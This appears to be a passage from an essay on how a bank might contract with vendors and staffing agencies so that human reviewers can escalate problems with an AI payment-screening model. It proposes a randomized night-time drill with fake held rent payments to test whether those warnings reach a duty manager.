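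The vendor would have to put the same terms in its contract with the agency, because the agency decides who gets a shift. The bank's contract with the developer may treat the details of updates as confidential, so it would also need to change to allow the update summaries. A summary such as "Since Monday, the model has been stricter about new account numbers" would be enough, and it wouldn't reveal how the model works.

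If the bank could have only two of these terms, the duty manager and the update summaries would be good choices. The direct line needs the duty manager because it is useless if nobody with authority answers it at night. The summaries would help people understand what is going wrong, which the Deepwater Horizon's crew apparently did not, even though they had permission to stop.

### An illustration: a drill at two in the morning

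The bank can test the terms by planting a problem that no reviewer can fix by releasing or blocking a single payment. For example, at 2 a.m. on an ordinary Tuesday, testers could make the model hold thirty fake rent payments to a made-up property company with a new account number. The vendor, the agency and the duty manager wouldn't know about the drill. The testers would first make sure that no real money could move, and one of them could end the drill in a real emergency.

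There are two versions, and the bank picks one at random. In the first, the model has become stricter about new account numbers, according to the update summary. In the second, the bank has a record of a tenant calling that evening about a suspicious email giving new payment details. In both, the reviewer should leave the payments on hold and call the duty manager within fifteen minutes. The duty manager then has half an hour to find the right explanation. The first version calls for changing the rule, and the second for keeping the block and warning the tenants.

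Using both versions stops people from learning that a burst of rent payments is always harmless. The testers record where the warning stops:

| What happens | What the bank should look at |
|---|---|
| The reviewer handles thirty separate alerts and reports no pattern | Her training, the time she has and how the screen groups alerts |
| She tells her team leader, who doesn't pass it on | Whether she knows about the direct line, and what the vendor rewards |
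| She calls, but nobody answers | The bank's night cover |
| The duty manager answers, but needs someone else's approval | The authority the bank has really given the duty manager |
| The duty manager picks the wrong explanation | Whether the duty manager can see the update notice and the customer's call |
| The duty manager changes the rule, but the model goes on holding payments | The bank's emergency contact at the developer |

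One drill tests only one shift, so the bank should repeat it every few months with different patterns and reviewers. After each drill, it should tell the reviewer what the problem was and what her call led to. Three months later, someone at the bank should compare the shifts the agency has offered her since the drill with those it has offered her colleagues.
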